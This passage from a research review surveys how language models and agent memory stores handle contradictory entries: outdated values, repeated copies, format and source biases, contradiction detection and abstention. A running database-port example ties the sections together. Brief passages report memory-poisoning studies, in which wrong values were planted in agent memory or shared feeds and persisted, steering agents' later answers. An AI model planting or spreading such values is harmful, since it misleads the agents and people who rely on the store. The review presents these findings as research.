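The newest entry can also be the wrong choice for a question about the past. The 960 temporal questions in ContextConflict mostly ask about a specific year. One asks which university the researcher Alvaro Mata attended in 2030. One text places him at Cleveland State University in the early 2000s, and in a news article dated December 2038, he has been at Macquarie University for 14 years. The answer is Macquarie, because he had been there since 2024. Someone who used only texts written by 2030 would wrongly answer Cleveland State. For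 a question about 2003, however, the newest text would be the wrong one to use.

GPT-5 answered 68.0% of these questions correctly, the best result of the seven models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.7% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 61.9%. Some of the errors may come from the questions themselves, since the article about Macquarie describes a researcher's job but the question is about where he "attended" university. Explicit dates are not enough for even strong models to choose reliably, though the scores don't show how many wrong answers came from preferring the newest date.

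*Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (Özer and Yıldız, 2025) tested models with different versions of the same Wikipedia page, on questions such as which team a player belonged to in a given year. Models did better with the version saved closest to that year than with the latest one. On questions Llama-3.1-70B had answered correctly without any text, its accuracy fell to 83% with the closest version and 76% with the latest. Later versions tend to be longer and contain more competing values, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the date.

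Özer and Yıldız also had a model extract the relevant facts from each page and store every fact with a timestamp. On questions Llama 3 8B had first answered wrongly, its accuracy was 83% with these dated facts and 73% with ordinary retrieval from the closest version. The larger Llama gained little over ordinary retrieval. Dated facts therefore seem to help mainly when the model is weak at working out dates itself.

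In law, using the latest version of a rule can be wrong, because a case may fall under a version that has since been replaced. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) tested models including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus and DeepSeek v3.2 on such cases. Even the most capable models often failed to set aside the newer law they had learned in training. The researchers therefore tested retrieval with an "as-of date", which filters for the law that applied at the relevant time.

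The same filter could go wrong in the port example if it used the date of writing. Suppose an agent asks why a backup failed on 20 March. The filter would return entry 12 but leave out entry 47, because it was written later, on 2 April. The agent would conclude that 5432 was the right port at the time, although it never was. The filter needs the date from which each fact holds, and a store that records only when agents wrote their entries doesn't have it.

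## Repetition, wording and format

Entry 12 and the two summaries give the port as 5432, and only entry 47 gives 5610. A model that picks the value given by the most entries will get the port wrong. Counting entries would make more sense if three people had each read 5432 off the server, since one conflicting note would then be a weak reason to reject that number.

### When more entries mean more support

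Suppose an agent records the correct port three times out of four, and the only candidates are 5432 and 5610. The agent has a 75% chance of writing 5432 if that is the port and a 25% chance if the port is 5610, so a note saying 5432 favours that port by 3 to 1. The ratios for independent notes multiply, so three notes saying 5432 favour it by 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1.

If the two summaries copied entry 12, they would list 5432 whatever the real port was, so each has a weight of 1 to 1. All three entries together still favour 5432 by only 3 to 1. Now suppose the writer of entry 47 checked the running server, so its evidence favours 5610 by 10 to 1.

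| How the summaries came about | Weight for 5432 | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Both writers checked the port themselves | 27 to 1 | 27 to 10 for 5432 |
| Each writer was as likely to check as to copy | 5.9 to 1 | 10 to 5.9 for 5610 |
| Both writers copied entry 12 | 3 to 1 | 10 to 3 for 5610 |

In the middle row, a summary agrees with entry 12 with probability ½ + ½ × 0.75 = 0.875 if the port is 5432, and ½ + ½ × 0.25 = 0.625 if it is 5610. Each summary therefore favors 5432 by 1.4 to 1, and 3 × 1.4 × 1.4 is about 5.9. The numbers are invented, but the same four sentences in the store can support either port, depending on how the summaries were produced.

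More entries therefore mean more support only if three conditions hold. First, each entry must be better than chance. An agent that fills in 5432 for every PostgreSQL database would write the same note whatever the port, so a hundred such notes provide no more support than one. Second, the writers' errors must be independent. Two agents that never saw each other's notes can still share an error because they read the same outdated file. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that read a shared feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, and neither a majority vote nor a judge with access to the original material brought the rate below 50%. Third, no entry may derive from another, and the port example fails this condition.

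How much a note is worth also depends on how common its mistake is. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, work out how far an ideal reader should move. If a writer is right with probability r, a report of value v favours v over another value by

r / [(1 − r) · ν]

where ν is the share of the writer's errors that come out as v. With r at 0.75, and nearly every wrong note giving the default, a report of 5432 is worth about 3 to 1. Few agents would write 5610 by accident. If one wrong note in a hundred did, entry 47 would favour 5610 by 300 to 1. That is too generous if 5610 belongs to some other database that the agent confused with this one. Still, one unusual value can reasonably outweigh several notes that repeat a default.

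### Early tests of the majority

Xie and colleagues gave models two to four passages in random order and varied how many supported the answer the model had learned in training. The table shows the memorisation ratio, a measure of how often models kept that answer, for questions about named entities.

| Model | 1 of 3 passages in support | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 30.0% | 43.0% | 63.3% | 86.2% |
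| GPT-4 | 50.3% | 65.4% | 75.4% | 91.0% |
| PaLM 2 | 15.8% | 56.8% | 53.9% | 69.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 21.6% | 58.4% | 62.9% | 72.9% |

GPT-4 kept its trained answer half the time when the passages against it outnumbered those for it two to one, so its trained knowledge counted for roughly as much as one extra passage. In the port example, trained knowledge and the majority both favour 5432. The last column is the closest to this example, and there all eight models in the study kept the trained answer 70% to 91% of the time.

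Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge*, gave Llama 2 7B sets of 5, 10 or 20 passages, with true and misleading ones in ratios of 2:0, 2:1, 2:2, 1:2 or 0:2. The model tended to favour the answer that more passages supported. In a wider test, all eight models did worse with equal numbers of true and misleading passages than with no misleading ones. The share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the response fell most for FLAN-UL2, from 71% to 42%, and least for ChatGPT, from 72% to 61%.

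These experiments established that models follow the majority, but they can't show whether that is an error. Language models wrote many of the passages for the experiments, so the passages were neither plain copies nor independent reports, and it was unclear how much weight a second passage deserved.

### Repeated text or additional sources?

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) separated the two in *Whose Facts Win?*. They showed 13 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, contradictory tables about fictional people, buildings and products, so the models couldn't rely on knowledge from training. One table was attributed to an invented government agency and the other to an invented social media account. With one table on each side, the models tended to favour the agency. The researchers then added to the account's side in three ways and measured how much the models' answer probabilities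 changed.

| What supports the social media version | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| The same account's table, shown twice | 30.0 points |
| Identical tables from two accounts | 33.9 points |
| One table credited to both accounts | 6.2 points |

The models responded mostly to how many times a table appeared. Showing one account's table twice moved them almost as far as adding a second account, even though the repetition added no evidence. Crediting one table to two accounts moved them much less than showing two separate tables, although the evidence was the same, and left the preference for the agency in place. Two accounts with identical tables may well have copied each other, which would justify discounting the second account but not a 30-point response to seeing the same account twice.

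The effect was even stronger when neither side had a named source, as in a store that doesn't record who wrote each entry. Schuster and colleagues compare it to the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before. Griffin and colleagues reported such an effect in a language model in 2023. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) notes that this model is now deprecated and that the result may not carry over to newer ones.

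Schuster and colleagues' tests have limits too. The models had to pick an answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. The repeated tables were also exact copies, whereas a memory store more often holds paraphrases.

Recent commercial models can handle dependent reports correctly if the prompt gives them all the information they need. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) wrote 2,976 small problems in which two sources each issue three reports about a yes-or-no fact. Each report is right 65% of the time. The problems vary in δ, the correlation between the correctness of reports from the same source. At δ = 0 the reports are independent, and at δ = 1 they always agree, like copies. The prompt states all of this, so every problem has an exact answer. The table gives the weight of three agreeing reports from one source, where 1 is the weight of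 a single report.

| δ | Correct weight | Weight given by Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.91 |

Haiku gave three copies of a report almost as much weight as three independent reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.002 of the correct weight at both middle levels. At those levels, GPT-6 Luna gave three agreeing reports less weight than a single report deserves. Opus and Sol reasoned before answering, while Haiku and Luna ran with reasoning off, so the gap may be due to reasoning as much as to differences between the models.

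The result is encouraging about models' ability to do the arithmetic, but the prompt told them which reports shared a source and how strongly the reports depended on each other. In the store, nothing in the text of the two summaries shows that their writers copied entry 12, so even a model that can discount copies may not recognize these as copies.

### Counting each source once

Shao and colleagues tested the obvious instruction, to count each source only once, and found that whether it helped depended on the model and the evidence. When the reports were independent, Opus and Sol followed the instruction and discarded good evidence, which raised their typical error from almost zero to about 21 percentage points. The instruction made Haiku's answers worse when the reports were independent and improved them about as much when the reports were copies. In the port example, the instruction would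 be right only if the summaries' writers had copied rather than checked the server.

Schuster and colleagues tried a more general warning, telling models that "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." The bias shrank, but usually not enough to restore the original preference for the agency. They then trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer with and without a repeated table, by minimising

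0.2 · KL(t(U), s(U)) + 0.8 · KL(t(U), s(R))

Here t and s are the answer probabilities of the original and the retrained model, U is a prompt without repetition, and R is the same prompt with one table repeated. The first term is meant to preserve the model's ordinary preferences, and the second penalises changes caused by the repetition. Retraining, combined with a prompt to consider the sources, cut the effect of repetition from 45.9 to 9.6 points in a comparison between an agency and an unnamed source. The ordinary preference for the agency also weakened, from 29.6 to 21.5 points. The training used exact copies, so it is unclear how the retrained model would treat a second agent that had actually checked and used its own words.

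A program could instead remove copies before the model reads them, but similar wording is not a reliable sign of copying. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) compares rewritten news stories with independent reports of the same event, and finds that embedding models rate the independent reports nearly as similar to the original as the rewrites. Copies should be even harder to identify among short notes, because two agents that separately check a port may both write "The staging database listens on port 5432". Removing one entry would discard real evidence, and the program could only avoid this with a record of where each agent got the number.

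### Relevance and signs of credibility

Besides being outnumbered, entry 47 doesn't name the database. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) paired contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with real web pages that disagreed. A page's relevance to the question influenced models far more than its style did. References and a confident tone either made no difference or made a page less convincing.

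If that holds for notes, naming the database will help a correction more than sounding certain or citing a log file. "Correction to entry 12: the staging database listens on port 5610" would be a better entry. It also avoids repeating 5432, which may be wise because a late mention of an old value misled Qwen2.5-7B. The evidence for a correction is still worth recording because a person or program may need to check it later.

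Retrievers are also biased. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) reports that embedding-based retrievers give higher scores to passages that repeat the name in the question and lower scores to longer ones. *Masking or Mitigating?* (2026) lists two further biases, towards the question's exact words and towards facts near the start of a passage. A correction that puts a paragraph of reasons before the number could therefore easily rank below the one-line error it corrects. The three entries with 5432 also fill three of the five places in a typical set of results, and two more copies of the error may leave no place for the correction.

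A source's name, as opposed to the style of its text, does seem to affect which information models prefer. All 13 models that Schuster and colleagues tested preferred information with a named source to information marked as having none, and 11 preferred both government agencies and newspapers to individuals. Models also tended to prefer newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. The sources were all fictional, so the models were responding only to the labels.

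This needn't contradict the finding about references. The web pages gave models plenty of text to judge by, whereas the tables differed only in one value and the source. Two bare notes about a port are more like the tables. Models may therefore prefer an entry signed "Infrastructure Team" to an unsigned one. This helps only if agents can't sign whatever name they like.

### Prose, tables and records

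Agents save information in many forms, such as prose summaries, status tables and lists of fields. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Format as a Prior*, tested whether the form alone affects which of two contradictory claims a model believes. They built 12,000 pairs of claims, each claim with its own evidence, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the evidence as prose, tables, infoboxes (fact boxes like Wikipedia's) and knowledge graphs, which list facts as subject, relation and object. They randomised the order and dropped any claim that a model could produce from its trained knowledge in 16 attempts.

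When the two pieces of evidence differed in format, the ten models usually gave only one side, mentioning both claims in 3% to 24% of their answers. That share rose markedly when both pieces were prose. Models also tended to choose the piece with more facts, so a rewrite that lost detail would have been at a disadvantage whatever its format. A second test therefore used prose and structured versions that contained the same facts.

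| Format competing with prose | Chosen over prose |
|---|---|
| Table | 39.8% |
| Knowledge graph | 33.6% |
| Infobox | 23.5% |

These are averages over the one-sided answers, and 50% would mean no preference. Knowledge graphs did better than tables in the main test but worse here, so the order among structured formats isn't settled. Prose beat both tables and infoboxes in both tests. Replacing 45% of the brackets, colons and separators in a structured piece made models less likely to follow it, although every fact was still there. Heavier damage made little further difference when the two pieces shared a format.

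Liu and colleagues found that, in three models, 82% of one-sided answers favoured the piece that had received less attention. When they forced equal attention on both pieces, more answers mentioned both claims, but the preference between formats hardly changed. Guo and colleagues did correct answers by redirecting attention, but they moved it onto the correct value itself, while Liu and colleagues balanced it across whole passages, which are mostly text other than the answer.

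In the port example, suppose that an agent saves the correction as a field in a status record, "port: 5610", while the error remains in a fluent summary. The difference in format makes the model more likely to choose the error, especially if software has cut the record off halfway through a bracket. Converting all entries to one format before the model reads them would be easy and would remove this bias, but it wouldn't identify the correct entry.

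### Notes written by models

According to Liu and colleagues' summary, Tan and colleagues (2024) found in *Blinded by Generated Contexts* that models prefer text they generated themselves to retrieved passages. Most entries in an agent's store were written by a model, so a general preference for model-written text would rarely decide between two entries. It could matter when an agent retrieves a note alongside text that no model wrote, such as a server's configuration file.

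Jin and colleagues' data partly fit this. Their true passages came from Wikipedia and their misleading ones from ChatGPT, in equal numbers. In five of the eight models, the answers shared more words with the misleading passages than with the true ones. For FLAN-UL2, 71% of the words in its answers also appeared in the misleading passages and 58% in the true ones. But ChatGPT was one of the three exceptions, which counts against the idea that models favour their own writing. ChatGPT had also written its passages specifically to answer the question, unlike Wikipedia's editors, so relevance could explain the difference equally well.

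The better-supported worry is that a model and its source will make the same mistake. Kawada and Kellis ran more than ten million trials with twelve models on arithmetic, logic and scientific problems, in which a tool or other outside source proposed an answer. Models accepted a wrong answer more readily when it was one they tended to give themselves. In one of their examples, a calculator reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, and a model that already tended to answer 137 is more likely to accept the result.

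They didn't test notes in a store, but the port example has the same structure. If the agent that wrote entry 12 guessed 5432 because it is the default, another agent built on the same model will find the entry plausible for the same reason. The second agent's agreement is then almost no additional evidence, even if it didn't copy the entry. Pasting in the server's own output, along with the command that produced it, would avoid this, because the number would then come from the server rather than a model's guess.

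## Noticing a contradiction and reporting it

Most of the experiments so far counted how often a model gave the right value. But a model that answers 5610 may have compared the entries and followed the correction, or it may never have noticed the contradiction.

Handling a contradiction well takes four abilities: detecting that entries disagree, locating the disagreement, choosing correctly when the evidence allows it, and reporting both sides when it doesn't. A model can have one of these without the next. It may detect that entries 12 and 47 disagree but misplace the disagreement, for instance by treating them as descriptions of different databases. It may correctly point to the two port numbers but wrongly answer 5432. Or it may answer 5610 because entry 47 begins with "Correction", but answer 5610 just as firmly when that word and the dates are missing and nothing shows which number is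 right.

### Telling the model to look

Wang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 passages that contradicted its trained knowledge and asked whether the two conflicted. The model detected only 14.4% of the contradictions, though almost every conflict it reported was real. When prompted to reason step by step, it detected 63.9%.

The researchers also gave the model a harder task, which was to judge whether a passage conflicted with its knowledge on one particular question. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 caught 86.0% of these conflicts, but about 60% of the conflicts it reported did not exist. In a third task, it had to answer a question once from the passage and once from its own knowledge. It got both answers right 3.1% of the time with a plain prompt and 56.9% of the time with instructions written for the task.

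In *WikiContradict*, Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024) collected 253 cases in which two passages contradict each other, taken from Wikipedia articles that editors had flagged as inconsistent. In one case, one passage says two monks know the recipe for Chartreuse, and the other says three. An answer counted as correct only if it gave both values, presented them as contradictory and preferred neither.

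On 48 hand-graded cases, Llama 3 70B scored 10.4% with an ordinary prompt and 43.8% when instructed to pay attention to contradictions. GPT-4 improved only from three correct answers to five. Both models usually answered correctly when given either passage alone, so they could extract the facts.

The instruction helped Llama mainly with explicit contradictions, where its score rose from 13.3% to 60.0%. When Llama had to infer the contradiction, its score rose only from 5.9% to 17.6%. For example, one passage gives the number of survivors from the sinking of the Lusitania, while the other says that 1,195 of the 1,959 people aboard died, so the model has to subtract to find that the passages disagree.

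In *Who's Who*, Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2024) asked 5,152 questions about people and things that share a name. One question is about George Washington's occupation. Its passages describe the president, an inventor and a jazz trombonist, and a correct answer has to cover all three.

| Model | One passage at a time | All passages, no warning | All passages, with a warning and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
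| GPT-3.5 | 97.9% | 36.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 95.9% | 28.2% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97.8% | 83.8% | 86.1% |

GPT-3.5 and Qwen both scored low, but they behaved in opposite ways. Pham and colleagues read up to 100 of each model's worst answers. GPT-3.5 had declined to answer in 99% of them, often with a note that several people had the name and a request to specify which one. Qwen had declined in only 8% and often picked one person. The scoring treats both behaviours as failures, even though GPT-3.5 had detected the problem and Qwen gave the reader no sign of it.

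### Two names for one singer

Newer models also report few contradictions unless the prompt allows for it. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) placed two contradictory sentences in separate news articles. For example, one sentence names John Delcroft as the original lead vocalist of Cinderfax, an invented band, and the other names John Ashwren. The researchers then asked 12 models who the singer was. When the text was about 1,000 words long, no model gave both names in more than 35 of 3,000 answers, and GPT-5.2 did so in only two.

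These figures overstate the problem, because the prompt limited answers to the full name and the reasoning models ran on their lowest setting. Without that limit on answers, GPT-5.2 gave both names in 37.1% of 3,000 answers. The smaller GPT-5-nano gave both in 12.2%, but in only 0.4% when the text was 25,000 words long.

Models still didn't mention most contradictions, but one sentence in the prompt made a large difference. Östling and Kurfalı also cite work by Lovering and colleagues (2025), in which leading models found about 60% of planted contradictions when told to look for them. Models can evidently detect more contradictions than they mention in ordinary answers, so a model may have found a contradiction even if it doesn't mention one.

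The articles were in English, Chinese, German, Russian or Turkish. To test for language bias, Östling and Kurfalı swapped the languages of the two sentences and counted how often the model's choice followed the language instead of the name. As a group, the models favoured every other language over Russian, although they could generally find names in Russian text that contained no contradiction. In the longest texts, they also favoured Chinese, though GPT-5.2 mostly favoured English. Several models favoured the language of the question.

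Östling and Kurfalı say that language decided fewer than 10% of cases, but this seems to be a miscalculation. They divide the count for one pair of languages by 1,200, the number of comparisons across all ten pairs. In their full tables, language decided 10% to 54% of comparisons in the longest texts, depending on the model, with GPT-5.2 the highest. An agent that corrects an English note in Russian may therefore put the correction at a disadvantage.

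### When nothing contradicts the old entry outright

A new entry can invalidate an old one without mentioning it. If an agent writes "The firewall in front of staging now blocks every port below 5500", an old entry that lists 5432 as a staging port is no longer valid for anyone outside the firewall, but the new entry doesn't contain that number.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 cases of this kind, set in conversations of up to 150,000 tokens. In some, both remarks concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In others, a change in one fact affects another, as when a user who cycles to work later mentions breaking a leg.

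Each case had three kinds of prompt. A direct question might be whether the user still cycles to work. An ordinary request might be for this week's commuting plan, which the model can only get right by taking the user's injury into account. A misleading request is worded as if the old fact were still true, such as a request for a bicycle maintenance plan because the user rides every day.

| Model and type of case | Direct question | Ordinary request | Misleading request |
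|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, same fact | 92.0% | 71.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, related fact | 69.0% | 55.0% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, same fact | 76.0% | 39.0% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, related fact | 42.0% | 23.0% | 3.5% |

Gemini scored 55.2% overall, the best of the nine models tested without a memory program. When both remarks concerned the same fact, Qwen recognised the outdated belief in 76.0% of cases but acted on the update in 39.0%.

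The scores on misleading requests are harder to interpret. A model that writes a bicycle maintenance plan for a user with a broken leg isn't clearly wrong, because the bicycle still needs maintenance. Some cases also depend on uncertain inferences. In one, a user who had settled in Portland finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat. This is meant to show that the user no longer lives there, but the user might be on holiday. The gap between scores on direct questions and ordinary requests is better evidence of a problem, because both depend on the same update.

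Chao and colleagues also examined why LightMem, a memory program running on GPT-4o-mini, failed. It retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the direct questions, but when it did, 56.1% of its answers were still wrong. The program also compared each new remark with stored entries when the remark arrived. The old remark was among the three closest entries in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of these old entries as needing an update. Checking for contradictions when a remark is stored can thus miss most contradictions of this kind, even when the check includes the right entry.

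The researchers' prototype, which decides at that point whether each old entry still holds, scored 68.0% overall with the same model. It handled about 90% of direct questions correctly, but only 32.0% to 43.0% of ordinary requests. Marking old entries as outdated helps a model recognise the change but doesn't ensure that the model acts on it.

### The right value without noticing the conflict

A memory program can also give the right answer without detecting a contradiction. *MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six such programs on simulated conversations. In some, a user states a lasting fact, such as a birthplace, and contradicts it at least ten sessions later. The benchmark treats the first statement as true and the second as false.

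Memobase gave the true value in 41.7% of these cases but recognised the contradiction in only 6.9%. A-Mem recognised contradictions most often, in 25.0% of cases, but gave the true value in only 26.4%.

A program that always kept the first value could score 100% on these questions without detecting a contradiction. In the port example, it would keep the wrong value. A user who gives a second birthplace may also be correcting an earlier mistake. Unless the conversation shows which statement is false, asking the user would be better than keeping the first one.

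### Contradictions that the evidence can't settle

*When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced TANGLE, a set of 541 cases in which the stored entries don't determine an answer. In 193 cases, the right value depends on a circumstance that the question leaves out. In 121, the user's habits keep switching back and forth. In the other 227, sources disagree and it is unclear which has authority, as when a written insurance policy conflicts with a verbal exception.

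Two models graded each answer from 0 to 4 on five criteria: noticing the conflict, explaining it, matching confidence to the evidence, asking for the missing information, and staying faithful to the entries. None of the five models tested, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 15 out of 20, even with all the relevant entries in the context. All five scored lowest on asking for the missing information. In the cases about changing habits, the average was about 3.5 for faithfulness but below 0.7 for asking. The models accurately described how the habit had come and gone, then gave advice as if the latest phase would last.

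Memory programs often lost part of the contradiction before the model could see it. MemOS had the highest average accuracy in the tests by Tao and colleagues, but it preserved the full conflict in only 46.2% of cases, compared with 91.7% for Letta. A program can therefore be relatively good at supplying right answers and still lose the information that shows an answer is uncertain.

For TANGLE, Yang and colleagues also tried simple rules, each on the type of case it seemed to suit. Taking the latest value, the majority value or the value from a preferred source always produced a single answer, although the evidence never justified one. In the cases that depended on circumstances, 71.5% of majority votes were tied or decided by a single vote, including 28.0% that were tied. A program that searched for opposing words found only 18.1% of the conflicts. Always asking, or always listing the alternatives,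 avoided false confidence but didn't necessarily explain the conflict.

TANGLE has no cases in which the evidence favours one value, so it can't show that recency or majority rules fail in general, or whether a model asks too often.

A more flexible method had the model decide, before writing its answer, whether to commit to a value, give a conditional answer, ask a question, verify, defer, or suggest a trial the user could undo. The prompt called for the least cautious action the evidence justified, and for more caution when a mistake would do more harm. Claude Sonnet 5 improved with this method. Gemini matched its confidence to the evidence better but left out more relevant information, so its overall quality hardly changed.

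### Declining to answer

In *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory*, Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky (2026) tested whether models abstain at the right times. They simulated 480 people whose habits appeared in five imperfect sources, including a planner that overstated their intentions and a device log with gaps. For each question, a model could choose an answer or abstain.

GPT-5.4 skipped roughly 5% to 8% of questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 235B skipped under 2%, and DeepSeek V3.2 skipped none. Abstaining raised accuracy on the remaining questions by less than two percentage points. The best language model reached 71.0% accuracy while answering 95.4% of the questions.

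A resolver trained on labelled examples to learn how each source tends to err was right 80.3% of the time when it answered every question. When it could abstain, it answered 78.3% of the questions and got 85.3% of those right. The language models had no such training and only flagged whether they would skip a question, while the resolver gave a numerical confidence to which the researchers could apply a threshold.

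Abstaining also loses some correct answers. Judging by its figures, the resolver would have answered about 62% of the skipped questions correctly. If a skipped question is worth nothing, skipping these is worthwhile only when a wrong answer does at least about 1.65 times as much harm as a right answer does good. The researchers did treat errors as worse than abstentions when they set the threshold, but that won't suit every use.

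### When a report is worth its cost

If a model reported every contradiction, readers might stop paying attention to the warnings that mattered. Murshed found that retrievers usually return old values along with the current one, so almost every answer about a changed fact would carry a warning, even when the order of the updates was clear.

When a model picks one value without mentioning the contradiction, it saves the reader time but makes errors hard to spot, since models rarely express doubt when they give an old value. If the reader is a person, a short note is a good compromise: "The port is 5610. Earlier notes gave 5432, but a later entry corrects them." The note takes a few seconds to read and helps anyone who has already copied the wrong number into a script. If nothing shows which number is right, the model should give both and suggest how to check.

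An agent that has to connect to the database can't act on two port numbers at once. It can choose one or ask a person, and asking is worthwhile if

(1 − p) · L > a

where p is the probability that its choice is right, L is the cost of acting on a wrong value, and a is the cost of asking. Suppose the agent has a 90% chance of choosing the right port, and asking takes five minutes of someone's time. If a wrong port only wastes a minute on a failed connection, the expected loss is six seconds, so the agent should just try. If it is about to overwrite the database it finds there, and a mistake would take ten hours to repair, the expected loss is an hour, so it should ask.

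Checking may be quicker than either. The agent can try port 5610 in a second or so, but a successful connection only shows that some program accepts connections there. The agent should also confirm that the program is the staging database before changing anything.

The formula also needs a reliable estimate of p, and the models' poor choice of questions to skip suggests that their own judgment isn't enough. A developer could measure how often a model chooses correctly between contradictory entries from the store it will use. Without that measurement, it is safer to decide based on the possible harm. The agent can act and mention the contradiction if the action is easy to undo, but should stop and ask if it isn't.

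## A shared store that holds an error and its correction

Adding entry 47 to the store doesn't by itself stop agents from using port 5432. The correction has to survive whenever software condenses old notes. An agent that needs the port has to search after entry 47 is added, the retriever has to return that entry, and the agent's model has to choose 5610. Even then, another agent that used 5432 earlier may write it in a new entry.

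Researchers have studied these steps separately, usually with a single agent or without a lasting store. So tracing a correction from start to finish means combining experiments that use different models, tasks and scoring.

### When an agent condenses its notes

Some agents keep a short summary instead of every entry and rewrite it after each session, so a correction survives only if the new version includes it. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) measured how much this hurts performance on 78 questions about facts that changed during a conversation. The questions came from LongMemEval, a set of long chat histories for testing memory. In one condition, the model read all the relevant sessions and then answered. In the other, it read one session at a time, kept notes of at most 300 characters, and answered from the notes alone.

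| Model | Correct from full sessions | Correct from condensed notes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 77% |

GPT-5.4 answered 13 questions correctly with the full sessions but not with the notes, and the reverse was true for one question. Patel attributes most errors to notes in which the relevant fact was missing or its old value had not been replaced. When asked where Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 answered that it had no information about her, although her move to the suburbs was in the sessions.

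All 78 questions are about changed facts, so the experiment can't show that updates are affected more than other facts. Notes of 300 characters would also leave out many unchanged facts. For the port, however, losing the fact altogether may do as much harm as losing only the correction, because an agent whose notes don't mention the port may fall back on 5432, the value its model learned in training.

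Longer notes didn't help in a smaller test with GPT-4.1 mini and 25 questions. When the history grew from about two sessions to about 48, accuracy fell from 68% to 28%. Raising the limit on the notes to about 7,150 characters left accuracy at 28%, because four wrong answers became right and four right answers became wrong. *Ground Truth First* (2026) describes this result as the curve of a single system, and 25 questions are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from more space. The extra sessions contained unrelated conversation rather than further updates, so the drop reflects facts getting lost in long histories, whether or not they have changed.

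Patel then trained Qwen2.5-3B on 2,000 synthetic conversations, rewarding it when it answered with the current value. Its accuracy on the 78 real questions rose from 9.0% (7 correct) to 16.7% (13 correct). The result suggests that models can learn to keep notes current, but it comes from a single training run, and Patel acknowledges that the increase may not be statistically significant.

*MemDoctor* (2026) reports an experiment that planted wrong values in an agent's memory and tracked them through later updates. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of the wrong values were still there. The planted values raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points over a control, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the altered record. When the model diagnosed these failures without feedback, it found nothing wrong in two thirds of them. With feedback, it mostly attributed them to the answering step, because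 the record seemed to support the answer.

A condensed memory can also lose an error without correcting it. In *KEEPER*'s kitchen case, the false claim about the metal pot became vague and then disappeared, although no update stated that the pot was empty. Neither source compares how long an error and its correction last when both start in the same notes.

### A plain old statement and a passing new one

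Even if the store keeps the correction, the retriever may not find it. *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant that their best five-kilometre time is 27:12. Months later, the user mentions a best time of 25:50 in passing. When the user asks for their best time, a retriever will tend to favour the older statement, because it gives the time as a plain fact in words close to the question, and the assistant then answers 27:12.

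The port example has the same problem, since entry 12 names the staging database and entry 47 doesn't. But an agent writing to a shared store can choose its words for later readers, while a runner talking about training has no reason to.

Poor matching explains only some of the old values that reach users. Qin and Lu tested MemoryOS, a memory program that retrieved five sessions for each question. It gave the old value on 19.4% of questions about replaced facts when the history held about 48 sessions, and on 22.6% when the history held only about two, both relevant. Retrieving five sessions should have returned both, so most of the errors in the shorter histories probably arose after retrieval.

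A retriever can also return every relevant entry but lose their chronological order. In another of Qin and Lu's tests, an object in a simulated household moved between one and eight times, and the retriever returned ten entries sorted by similarity. The model, Qwen3-4B, had to name the object's current location.

| Moves | Correct, sorted by similarity | Correct, in order of arrival |
|---|---|---|
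| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 72.9% | 100% |
| 4 | 42.9% | 98.6% |
| 8 | 25.0% | 94.3% |

The ten entries nearly always included the object's whole history, so most failures came from having to reconstruct the order. The comparison slightly favours the second column, which included only the target object's history, while the sorted entries also included moves of other objects.

The same study contains one of the few tests with a correction in the strict sense. An entry wrongly recorded that an object had moved, and a later entry retracted this without repeating the original location. When the model read retrieved entries, it recovered the original location in 97.9% of cases if the retraction came right after the error, and in 92.0% if 32 unrelated entries came between them. These are good results for a small model, but the retraction named the wrong value, and an earlier entry had given the right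 one. By contrast, entry 47 doesn't mention 5432, and no earlier entry gives 5610.

Even with both entries in its context, a model may still choose the old value, as the swapped-statement test showed.

### Agents that looked too early

An agent that searches a shared store before a correction arrives may miss it, even if the correction is easy to find. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) tested agents that each needed a value from a partner and could exchange values through a store. Every agent listed the store's contents at its first step, when the store was still empty. The partner's first entry typically arrived one step later.

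What the agents did next depended on one clause in the task. With the clause, 99 of 100 GPT-6 Astra agents in one implementation and 97 of 100 in a second listed the store again and read the partner's entry. Without it, no agent in either implementation listed the store after the partner had written. In many cases the partner had written nothing, but 13 agents in one implementation and 15 in the other were still working when an entry was available and did not list the store again.

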